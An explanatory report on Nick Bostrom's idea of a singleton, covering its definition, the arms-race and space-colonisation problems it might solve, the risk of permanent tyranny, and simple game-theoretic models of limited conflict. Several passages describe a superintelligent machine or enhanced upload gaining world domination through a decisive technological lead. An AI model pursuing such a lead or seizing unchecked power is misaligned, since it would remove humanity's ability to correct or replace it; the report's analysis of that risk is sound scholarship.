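# Singleton governance: one authority at the top, permitted conflict below, and the risk of lock-in

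## What is a singleton, and what is it not?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in informal remarks in 2002. He wrote them up in 2005, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in a short note that the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* published in 2006. In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member, which in Bostrom's use corresponds to whoever or whatever makes the final decisions.

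The term appears mostly in writing about the long-run future, usually in contrast to a multipolar world, which, like the present one, has several independent powers at the highest level and none above them. Under a singleton, states, firms, creeds and individuals could still compete, and even fight, as long as the agency at the top could stop them if it chose. A singleton need not be a uniform world or a world government, though it is easily mistaken for either.

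### Self-protection and control

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) lists two powers that such an agency would have. One is self-protection, the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy. An internal threat might be a coup, a seceding province or a company that grows strong enough to ignore the law. An external threat might be a rival state or, further off, another civilisation. The agency need not use this ability to have it, so one that could subdue a rebellious province but prefers to negotiate still has the power. It must also be able to protect its supremacy as well as its existence. A small mountain state with excellent defences may be sure of its survival, but it is supreme only over its own citizens.

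The other power is effective control over the major features of the agency's domain. Bostrom's examples are taxation and the allocation of territory. He does not say how many other features the agency must control. His examples suggest not many, since an agency could settle borders and taxes while leaving wages, worship and literature alone.

An agency could have either power without the other. An automated weapon in orbit might be able to destroy any force sent against it but have no means of collecting a tax or drawing a border. Nobody could overthrow it, but it would not govern anything. A world parliament that set taxes everywhere but depended on an army it did not command could govern only as long as the generals allowed it to.

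Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* has a shorter definition. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group summary of one of the book's chapters, gives it as a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. A coordination problem is a situation, such as an arms race, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could have been. In the 2005 note, the ability to solve such problems is a property that all singletons share, alongside the two powers. The change of emphasis matters because a world might conceivably solve its coordination problems without a ruler, and two of Bostrom's own examples are of that sort.

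### Rulers, codes and shared values

Bostrom's other examples have an identifiable decision-maker. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship; Bostrom writes that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A superintelligent machine would be one if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would a "transcending upload", a biological mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, if it achieved world domination. *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom's survey of threats to humanity's long-run potential, describes how this might happen. Extra computing power makes the upload more intelligent, and it then designs a better successor. If this process accelerates suddenly, one mind becomes superhuman while everyone else stays at roughly the same level.

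Two of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. In the first, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values or goals. Bostrom counts these values, together with everyone who embraces them, as an "agency" in a broad sense. In the second, a single self-enforcing moral code spreads across the world. The code requires its followers to treat one another better than outsiders, for instance in trade or defence. Once enough agents follow it and can monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders do better by joining, even if they care nothing for the code itself. For Bostrom, a universally adopted code is a singleton only if it is also prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society.

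The moral code probably doesn't stretch the concept of a singleton too far. Bostrom builds enforcement and coordination into the example, and a population that punishes every defector and moves together towards a goal does much of what a government does. The convergence of values is harder to accept, because he attaches no such conditions to it. People can hold the same values and still fight. If everyone puts their own children first, for example, they may compete for the same land. The shared values would therefore have to favour the same outcome for the world, whoever holds them. Even then, the parties might disagree about facts. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, an undated paper by Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, examines whether deliberate choice or competition will shape the future. It suggests that German, Russian and Austrian leaders might have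 avoided the First World War if they had foreseen that the fighting would become total. Assadi thinks obstacles to coordination are worst where preferences differ, which implies that convergence would reduce them but not remove them all. And if one culture later changed its values, agreement among the rest would not restrain it unless they were also ready to act together.

Assadi draws the lines differently, treating world government and strong multilateral coordination as separate routes by which humanity might escape competitive pressure. One of his examples of coordination is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where in the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places, drew lots for the places and moved along one place each day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves, with no outside power over them. A worldwide scheme of that kind, if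 it governed enough of life, would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense because it would be a self-enforcing code, while Assadi would class it as coordination without a government.

Bostrom's broad definition suits his purpose, since he wants one word for every structure that can solve global coordination problems. But anyone asking how a singleton might correct its mistakes has to distinguish between the kinds it covers. A parliament or a dictator can consider a new problem and change course, whereas a code has no office that could revise it, and shared values change only when the people who hold them do.

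### Wider than world government, and sometimes narrower

"Singleton" and "world government" are sometimes used loosely as synonyms. The online post *Singleton: the risks and benefits of one world governments*, for example, puts "a singleton" in brackets after "a single world government". But a government in the ordinary sense is more specific. Assadi starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state as a human community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical violence within a territory, and drops the territorial limit to define a world state. A singleton need not meet the rest of that definition. A superintelligent machine is not a human community, and a world dictator may hold power that nobody regards as legitimate.

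Bostrom also warns against assuming that a singleton would have the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, inefficiency and micromanagement. Some singletons would have them, but others might enforce a few background conditions so unobtrusively that the inhabitants hardly noticed.

A singleton also does not have to be monolithic. It could contain what Bostrom calls "an enormous variety of independent agents", each with its own goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and those inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what the singleton does. Only the top level has to be a single agency, one that no other agency can overrule or overthrow. Below it, rival churches may compete for converts and firms for customers. The top level could stop any of this but allows it within limits that it enforces on everyone. If there were conflict it could not stop, the order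 would not be a singleton. This report calls the permitted rivalry "permitted conflict" and the limits "ground rules", although neither term is Bostrom's.

A world government can also fail to be a singleton. Bostrom's example is a government of the whole Earth with independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. It would not control its neighbours' weapons and policies, so its position would resemble that of a large state today. If two civilisations are so far apart that neither can ever affect the other, each can be a singleton in its own region, and Bostrom allows that the universe might hold many singletons. Whether a government is a singleton therefore depends on which other civilisations are within reach. Assadi avoids the difficulty by using "world" to include any places in space that humans or their successors control, so a government of Earth alone, with free colonies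 beyond it, would not count as a world government. In a note, he mentions the researcher Lukas Finnveden's point that the problem could return each time civilisations from different planets meet.

### Four orders that fall short

The United Nations lacks both powers. Bostrom considers the UN and the League of Nations the two most ambitious attempts so far at a limited form of world government. The UN does not tax the world's population, and it does not allocate territory on its own authority. Any force it has comes from member states, and the strongest of them can veto the use of that force. Assadi finds the same weakness in global institutions generally, which cannot really use force against a state that defies them and have to rely on inducements such as aid or access to markets. He adds that if they enforced their decisions directly, they would have become a world government.

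A hegemon, meaning a state much stronger than any other, is not a singleton if it has nuclear-armed rivals, though it can look like one to its weaker neighbours. It cannot prevent an external threat to its existence, and its control over major features stops at its rivals' borders. Wealth alone does not make it a singleton either. Assadi suggests that a coalition with 5 per cent of the world's output might have significant leverage over one with the other 95 per cent if it had nuclear weapons. He points to North Korea, whose economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's but whose political influence is much more than a twentieth of South Korea's. New technology could change the hegemon's position. If it were the only nuclear power that learned to block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world, and it would be on its way to the self-protection it had lacked.

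A federation whose members may leave is a more difficult case. If a departing member becomes a fully independent power, the federation cannot prevent an internal threat to its supremacy, so it lacks self-protection however much it controls while everyone stays. But if the federation could stop the departure and permits it on condition that the leaver keeps no forces able to threaten the others and accepts inspection, the leaver has changed its administration and remained inside the order. The case therefore depends on whether the centre permits exit or is unable to prevent it, which can be unclear in real federations. Weber held that under a state all others may use force only so far as the state permits. Assadi applies this to the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, and cannot tell whether it was one state or many. He expects the same doubt about any similar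 confederation of the world.

The last case is a treaty body that controls one weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency has less power than that. As Assadi describes it, the agency helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds to be building bombs. A commenter under Grace's summary recalls the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put all nuclear weapons and nuclear power under an international organisation. The Soviet Union refused it. Such a body would not have controlled taxes, territory or most other things. It could not protect itself if ordinary armies could seize the stockpile, but if nothing could resist the weapon, it could probably use its monopoly to gain control of whatever else it wanted.

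Commenters in the same thread disagreed about how narrow a singleton could be. One of them, diegocaleiro, proposed that it could be a specialist, able to hold the pressures of evolutionary selection in check "and nothing else". The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a singleton with such a limited capacity would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would mean. His doubt seems justified, because an agency that could hold selection in check everywhere would have to control a great deal and so would hardly be a specialist.

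### Will there be one?

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls the question open but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not.

He begins with the historical growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to multinational organisations and regional alliances. If the trend continues, it ends in a single order. Assadi extends the trend back into biology, from single cells to animals that live in groups, but also points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world and that history so far has always involved many competing entities. Both readings fit the record, but the extrapolation is weakest at the last step, because rivalry with outsiders may have driven much of the earlier growth, and a worldwide order would have no outsiders.

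Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and artificial intelligence might all make a singleton easier to form. Cryptography might make one harder to form, at least if it relies on strong central control, because it lets people hide more of their dealings from a ruler as life and commerce move online. Bostrom does not say which effect would be stronger.

The most debated argument is that a single agency could gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules), then use its superiority to keep everyone else from catching up. According to Grace's account of the 2014 book, the outcome depends on the gap between the leader and the rest. In the past, leading projects have been ahead by a few months to a few years. If progress accelerates steeply, even a short lead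 in time can become a large lead in capability, because the leader may finish before the runner-up's progress speeds up.

In a reply that Grace printed with her summary, Christiano objected that new technologies usually spread, because a small group with an advantage still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world and usually gains more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. Even in war, he expected coalitions to share technology until at most a handful of factions remained, which would still be a multipolar world. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a project with a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold jump, and a large state would need a smaller one. Assadi draws a comparison with Britain, whose share of world output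 rose from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent during the industrial revolution. A similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to 95, but it might also happen in several countries at nearly the same time and leave the balance of power unchanged. A decisive lead is therefore a more plausible route for a great power than for a small laboratory, though even a great power would have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons.

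A singleton might also come about by consent. Bostrom argues that if some global problems require a singleton, support for one could grow as those problems become more pressing, and that a catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But he also says that "enlightened resistance" may make a singleton less likely if the costs and risks of creating one exceed the benefits.

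A singleton need not be permanent under Bostrom's definition, though he suggests that one might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Assadi notes that a world government could last a million years and still have ruled for only a tiny part of the time the Earth can support life. If a singleton did become perpetually stable, its formation could be a case of lock-in, an event after which some important and previously uncertain feature of the long-run future has far fewer likely outcomes.

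## Which problems need a single top level, and what does it risk?

Most of the case for a singleton rests on the coordination problems it could solve. Bostrom lists four that may be insoluble with many agencies at the highest level: arms races, a race to colonise space, one state or elite capturing a decisive technology and then taking enormous resources for itself, and evolutionary pressures that lead to a terrible future. The arms race is the easiest to quantify.

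### An arms race between two states

Suppose two states must each decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds it, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one builds it, that state can dictate terms and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both build it, both have paid for weapons that give neither an advantage, so each gets 2. The table shows the payoffs for one state, and the other state faces the same choice.

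| This state's choice | Other state restrains | Other state arms |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Arm | 4 | 2 |
| Arm and pay a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without a penalty, a state does better by arming, whatever the other state does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other restrains itself, and 2 instead of 1 if the other arms. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Both states therefore arm and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves. Exchanging promises beforehand would not help, because each state would still do better by breaking its word.

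Suppose an authority above both states takes 2 from any state that arms. If the other state restrains itself, a state now gets 2 from arming and 3 from restraint. If the other state arms, it gets 0 from arming and 1 from restraint. Restraint is therefore dominant, so both states get 3 and the authority never has to collect the penalty. Without a penalty, arming gains a state 1 in either case, so any certain penalty above 1 would be enough. If the authority catches only some offenders, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 1, so a penalty of 2 works only if the authority catches more than half of them.

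The authority must also be strong enough to punish a state that has just armed. Independent states have nobody above them who can do this. Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace*, an essay from the 1790s, describes war as the only way such states can press their claims against each other, with each judging its own case. Victory ends the war but does not decide who was right.

The Cold War had much the same structure. The two superpowers had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986. Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, even though getting rid of most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars and all sides accepted that the danger was real.

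### A race to colonise space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, analyses a much larger race, between colonists spreading through space in a wave from one origin. Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. In his model, the colonists compete for "oases", places such as stars that have resources in otherwise nearly empty space. A ship, which Hanson calls a seed, lands at an oasis and founds a colony, which grows and then launches seeds of its own. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star against settlers who arrive at a large fraction of the speed of light.

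Every colony faces a trade-off. The longer it grows, the more seeds it can afford, but the later they leave. Faster or tougher seeds cost more, so it can launch fewer of them. Many seeds die on the way, through breakdowns or collisions with dust. Hanson writes the expected number of survivors as

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources after it has paid for a launching facility, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive. A colony that can afford 1,000 seeds, of which one in a hundred survives, has a G of 10.

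At the front of the wave, nearly every star is unoccupied, so each seed that survives the trip finds a home. A lineage with a G of 10, meaning that on average ten of the seeds each colony launches survive to found another, has far more offspring than it needs to replace itself. It could therefore leave each star sooner with fewer seeds, or fly further between stops. Colonists who do this pull ahead, and those of their descendants who do the same reach the next stars first. Faster colonists can overtake these leaders in turn, as long as the leaders still have surplus offspring to trade for speed. The process ends when G has fallen to 1, and the front then moves at the highest speed at which a lineage can still replace itself. Colonists who would rather live more slowly can do so, but they fall behind the front and find the stars ahead already taken.

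The race uses up whatever supports rapid growth. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Much of the stars' light and mass might remain, because collecting them takes too long to be worth the effort. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations. Bostrom takes the model as a prediction of what happens without a singleton. On this reading, the main loss is what people could have done with the resources that support rapid growth if they had not used them up in the race.

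The result depends most on two assumptions. The first is that colonists differ enough in their values, and have enough freedom and time, for the fastest to take over the front. The second is that nobody can enforce property rights in empty stars. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped changing. He says his most serious omission may be slower waves of colonists with other preferences, and that later work should model coordination between colonies. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. Long flights and few generations might produce different behaviour.

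A partial agreement might not be enough to stop the race. In a 1998 mailing-list discussion, Wei Dai suggested that if whole regions coordinated internally, the pressure for speed would apply only at their borders, and the interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* that he doubted this would last very long, though somebody would have to work out a model to be sure. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that our descendants' behaviour would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era. If his model is right, a coalition that slowed down alone would lose the stars to those who kept racing, so a rule against racing would have to bind everyone able to reach the stars.

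### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Both of these races have known participants, but in his 2019 paper Bostrom considers dangers that nobody has discovered yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

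Bostrom's main illustration begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have tried to keep the secret, but other physicists would have found it, and governments could not have removed all glass and metal. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city, and others would have done the same.

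Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three defining features: states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing acts that almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, so that many pursue their own interests and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

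He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type-1, "easy nukes".** Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. Very few people would want to, but among billions there would be enough.
- **Type-2a, "safe first strike".** A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. If missile submarines were easy to track, for instance, neither nuclear power could count on being able to retaliate, and each might attack for fear of being attacked.
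- **Type-2b, "worse global warming".** A great many people each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as they might if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Bostrom thinks that a saving of perhaps less than 1 per cent of annual income could tempt half the world's population into such an action.
- **Type-0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology has a hidden risk, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into another form of matter.

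Bostrom doubts that the world could avoid these dangers by giving up research or by changing people's motives. He thinks that ending all invention is hardly realistic, and that it would do so much harm that it would itself be a catastrophe. Halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the danger from "easy nukes" by only 5 or 10 per cent, because with some technologies one such person would be enough. Effective policing, with the surveillance it requires, could stop individuals, but it could not stop a state that had its own reason to strike first, or make a state cut emissions if it preferred to let others pay for the cuts.

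These cases need an authority over states. It could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send its own inspectors to check, or it could keep an arsenal in case anyone cheated. The danger from individuals may also require such an authority. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to police its population would endanger everyone else. Accidents are different, since Bostrom defines them as cases in which the main actors would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated well.

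Bostrom has in mind a powerful but narrow authority. It must reliably prevent wars between great powers, races to build weapons of mass destruction and the very worst damage to shared resources, but it need not make states cooperate on anything else. For the hypothesis, a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be sufficient. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He leaves aside most of the arguments against global governance.

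Hanson replied in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also cited the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law". The lack of data counts against the claim that the world is already growing more vulnerable, but less against the hypothesis itself, because a black ball might arrive without any earlier trend. The warning about extreme cases is harder to dismiss, because an authority built for the worst invention anyone can imagine would also hold its power in all the years when no such invention appeared.

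### What belongs at the top

None of these writers gives a general test for which problems need a single top level, but their cases suggest one. A problem belongs there if nobody can contain its harm where it arises and no coalition can stop that harm without everyone else's cooperation. Both conditions are necessary. A country ruining its own schools doesn't meet the first, because most of the harm stays at home. Five countries polluting a lake that only they share meet the first but not the second, because they can deal with the harm themselves.

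Only some wars meet the test. When two small states fight over a valley with rifles and artillery, most of the damage stays near the valley, and stronger neighbours could stop the fighting if they chose. But a war with weapons that could devastate the world would affect countries that took no side, and a coalition cannot forcibly disarm a nuclear power outside it without risking the war it wants to prevent. The top level would therefore need to control such weapons and any conflict likely to lead to their use, but it would not have to abolish all fighting.

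Tax competition has the same structure as the arms race. Each government can attract capital by lowering its rates, and all may end up with less revenue than they wanted. But a coalition of countries with large markets could protect much of its revenue by taxing firms on the profits from sales there, wherever they are registered. Tax competition may also do some good. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in "The Totalitarian Threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that governments treat their citizens better when they have to compete for people and capital. So a race that leaves its participants worse off does not by itself justify a single authority.

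Religious rivalry mostly belongs below the top level. A church that loses members to another can go on preaching, and nobody elsewhere needs protection from the result. Still, Kant wrote in *Perpetual Peace* that differences of religion and language tend to produce hatred and pretexts for war. If a religious quarrel led to a war with weapons of mass destruction, or a sect tried to release a deadly virus, the top level would have to act because of the weapons or the virus, whatever the creed, and could still leave churches free to compete.

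Climate change is a borderline case. A coalition responsible for most emissions could prevent most of the warming without the other countries' help. But if those countries emitted enough to cause a disaster by themselves, or took over the industries that the coalition had given up, the problem would need a top-level authority. Whether it needs one can therefore change with technology and with the size of the countries that stay out.

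### All the eggs in one basket

Even a narrow authority of this kind could go bad, and nobody could then correct it. Bostrom gives this as a major risk of creating a singleton. States can go bad too, but if a singleton does, so does a whole civilisation.

The objection is that a world government makes tyranny over everyone more likely, even if the average share of people living under tyranny stays the same. Suppose any government has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a tyranny in a given century. With ten independent states of equal size, a tenth of humanity will live under tyranny on average, but the chance that all ten states become tyrannies is one in ten billion. With one world government, the average is still a tenth, but the chance that everyone lives under tyranny is one in ten. Real states copy and conquer each other, so the chance that all ten become tyrannies is much higher than one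 in ten billion. Still, as long as some states remain free, the others have a way to become free again.

Bostrom describes several ways a badly run state can recover. If its economic system is ruinous, it may fall behind its competitors, other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Science and technology from elsewhere may eventually reach it, and more successful societies can inspire reform or revolution. None of this would work in a bad singleton, because nothing would be outside it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes the same point about emigration, since people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". It adds that voters, who already know too little about national politics, would know even less about a world government.

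In his 2019 paper, Bostrom raises the objection against his own proposal. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured a world government, the regime might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way. Such a government might also seem less legitimate and drift away from the public interest because it would be so far from the people it ruled.

### Despotism and the missing outside world

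Kant had a similar fear, although he accepted much of the argument for a world state. He thought that reason required states to give up their lawless freedom, as individuals had done, and form a growing state of nations that would eventually include them all. But states did not want this, so they rejected in practice what he thought was correct in theory. He settled for an alliance of free states as a "negative surrogate" for a world republic. The alliance would hold back war, but hostile passions could always break out again.

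Kant was more afraid of one power absorbing the others. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. Despotism makes peace by weakening everyone, on what he calls "the graveyard of freedom". He preferred a peace that rests on a balance of powers in vigorous competition. His objection applies more to an empire that absorbs its rivals than to a republic that they join willingly, but his doubt that laws can hold over a large territory could apply to both.

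Kant expected a universal despotism to fall apart, but Caplan fears that it might last. He defines totalitarian regimes by their attempt to transform human behaviour, and estimates that such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main ones did not last long, and he asks whether they were bound to fail or whether the world was lucky. Nazi Germany fell only through military defeat. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even while millions starved. Change came under their successors, Khrushchev and later Gorbachev in the Soviet Union and Deng Xiaoping in China. Caplan concludes that succession was the weak point, because the systems ended when new leaders would no longer sacrifice lives and wealth to keep them going, not when they became impossible to sustain.

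He thinks the new leaders were less committed mainly because freer countries existed alongside theirs. Senior officials saw more of those countries than anyone else did, and could tell that people there were richer and happier. A regime could protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it could no longer borrow ideas from abroad, and would fall so far behind that its neighbours might remove it at little risk to themselves.

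A totalitarian world government could survive stagnation, since its officials would have no better society to compare it with and no competitor could overtake it. Stagnation might even help it stay in power, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against dangerous change. Caplan adds that having several governments would not prevent this if all were totalitarian. In George Orwell's *1984*, three such states fight endlessly, and no official in any of them sees a better way to live.

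Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these figures involve guesswork. By his estimates, unification would make this outcome 250 times as likely as it would be if the number of countries did not fall, but a united world would still probably avoid it.

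His history rests on very few cases, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one. The influence of the outside world is hard to separate from other causes. Stalin's successors, for example, had reason to end a terror that could have killed them too, whatever they knew about the West. *Stable totalitarianism*, a later overview, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual reasons such regimes fall. A world government would have no foreign enemies, but it might still face resistance, and its rulers would still die unless technology could prevent it.

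Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically, but he worried that it might decay later, when no free country remained outside it. He also doubted that one nation could keep a technological breakthrough to itself long enough to subjugate the others. If he is wrong, preserving independent states may protect the world less than his estimates imply.

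### Treaties and internal diversity

Both having a world government and lacking one carry risks. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008), J. Hughes answered a speaker who had called the risks of government "quite severe" by pointing out that anarchy has risks too. Critics of world government can reply that states have other ways to cooperate. The blog post *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems* argues that a problem can be too big for any one nation and still not require a world government.

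The arms race shows how a treaty could work. Suppose the two states choose again every year. Each restrains itself as long as the other does, and arms permanently after any breach. A state that cheats gains 1 this year, because it gets 4 instead of 3, and loses 1 in every later year, because it gets 2 instead of 3. If it values each year at a fraction d of the year before, its later losses are worth d / (1 − d) today, which is at least as large as its gain if d is one half or more. Two patient states can therefore keep to the treaty without any authority above them, if each can see what the other is doing.

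This reasoning fails if a single breach can decide the outcome. A state that destroys its rival in a surprise attack need not fear later retaliation, which is why "safe first strike" is such a difficult case. Treaties also take time. Bostrom notes that negotiation, domestic opposition and states that hold out for better terms can delay an agreement for decades, while a new weapon might leave much less time. Bostrom gives treaties part of the credit for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons, but treaties have not eliminated those weapons. Caplan would also object to some treaties. He warns that a world environmental agency powerful enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, and could grow into a government.

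Those who still think a singleton is necessary can point to Bostrom's suggestion that a good one might deliberately maintain different societies and regions within itself. If provinces set their own economic policies and people could move between them, a badly run province would lose residents to its neighbours and could copy what worked there. This would restore several of the correctives that now operate between states, at least for mistakes made by provinces.

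Diversity among the provinces would help much less with a mistake at the top, because no province could overrule the top level or shelter anyone from it. A free and prosperous province might still shake the faith of officials at the centre, as the West did in Caplan's account of the Soviet Union, but that would give a totalitarian centre a reason to shut the province down. No outside power could stop a bad top level from abolishing diversity, so diversity would survive only if something within the singleton protected it.

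## How can conflict below coexist with coordination above?

A singleton that preserves different societies has to accept some hostility between them. Provinces that compete for residents and trade will also quarrel over borders and water, and their churches will try to convert each other's members. The means the rivals use and what the winner gets determine how much of this the singleton has to restrict.

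### Limits on different kinds of conflict

A conflict can spread beyond the lower level in four ways. The rivals may acquire weapons that could defeat the top level or devastate the world. They may attack bystanders, who will look for protectors elsewhere. The damage may spill over to neighbours, who then join in. Or the prize may be valuable enough for the winner to challenge the top level. The top level can therefore cap weapons, attacks on bystanders, spillover and the value of the prize. The table lists the caps that matter most for six kinds of conflict.

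| Conflict | Means | Stakes | What the top level would have to cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market competition | Prices, products, advertising | Customers and profits | Spillover such as pollution; the prize, if a monopoly would give one firm control over weapons or food |
| Elections | Persuasion and votes | Office for a fixed term | The prize: winners may not cancel the next election or seize the losers' property |
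| Lawsuits | Evidence and argument | Money, property or a ruling | The prize: winners may take only what the court awards, and may not collect it by private force |
| Rivalry between creeds | Preaching, schooling, example | Converts | Victims: no forced conversion and no punishment for leaving |
| Sabotage | Secret damage to a rival's property | The rival's ability to compete | Victims and spillover: no attacks on hospitals or water supplies, and no tools that spread by themselves |
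| Limited war | Armed force | Territory or obedience | Weapons, victims, spillover and the prize |

Elections show why it matters to limit what the winner gains. A losing party keeps its property and freedom and can stand again in a few years. If the winners could jail the losers and cancel the next vote, the losers would have good reason to fight. Creeds need few limits as long as they rely on preaching, but a church that can kill people for leaving no longer has to persuade them to stay.

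Sabotage is harder to contain, because the attacker hides. A computer virus that targets one factory may spread to hospitals, and the factory's owners may retaliate against the wrong competitor. A top level could permit sabotage between rivals who had agreed to it and named the targets beforehand, but that would be closer to a war game. A ban on ordinary sabotage would probably be easier to enforce than limits on it.

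Limited war needs all four caps at once. Suppose two provinces claim the same valley. The top level might let them fight with rifles but not missiles, only inside the valley, after the residents have moved out, and with nothing but the valley at stake. Once one side starts to lose, it will be tempted to break these rules, because a forbidden missile could turn the battle. It will hold back only if the punishment would be worse than defeat. If defeat means losing one valley, the threat of losing two may be enough. But if defeat means the death of its people, no punishment could leave them worse off, and the top level would have to destroy the missile before anyone fired it. A cap on the prize therefore makes the other caps easier to enforce.

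### A contest with a spending limit

The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simple model of rivals who spend resources to win a prize. Suppose two equal rivals seek a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first wins with probability x / (x + y), and its expected gain after costs is

100x / (x + y) − x

Each extra unit of spending improves its chances by less than the one before. It should therefore stop at the point where one more unit would add exactly one unit to its expected winnings. Calculus gives this condition as

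100y / (x + y)² = 1

The rivals are equal, so both spend the same amount. Putting y = x turns the condition into 100 / (4x) = 1, which gives x = 25. Each rival spends 25 for an even chance of winning 100, and expects to be 25 better off. Together they waste 50, half the prize, since each would have the same chance of winning if both had spent 1.

Suppose an authority limits each rival's spending to 5. Each would still like to spend more, because when its rival spends 5, the next unit would add about 5 to its expected winnings, so both spend up to the limit. The waste falls from 50 to 10, the odds stay at one half, and each rival expects to gain 45 instead of 25. The authority has saved 40 without choosing the winner, so the limit is worth having if it costs less than 40 to enforce.

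The model assumes the spending is pure waste. This is roughly true of artillery shells but less true of market competition, where a losing firm may still have given its customers a better product. Limiting spending there could destroy something useful.

When rivals are unequal, a limit on spending can change who wins, even if the authority does not mean to favour anyone. The limit takes away the advantage of wealth but leaves the advantage of skill. Suppose one rival can afford only 5. Without a limit, the richer rival would do best to spend about 17, and it would win 78 per cent of the time. A limit of 5 cuts its chance of winning to 50 per cent and its expected gain from about 60 to 45, so it has a reason to resist the limit. Suppose instead that one rival is more skilled and gets twice as much out of every unit it spends. Without a limit, both rivals spend about 22. The skilled rival wins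 two times in three, with or without a limit of 5.

A rival can gain by evading the limit, just as it can by being wealthier. If it secretly spends 17 while the other keeps to 5, it can expect about 60 instead of 45. The honest rival can expect only 17, less than the 25 it would have had with no limit at all. To deter evasion, the authority needs an expected penalty of more than 15, which means an actual penalty of about 31 if it catches half the offenders. If it catches nobody, both rivals go back to spending 25.

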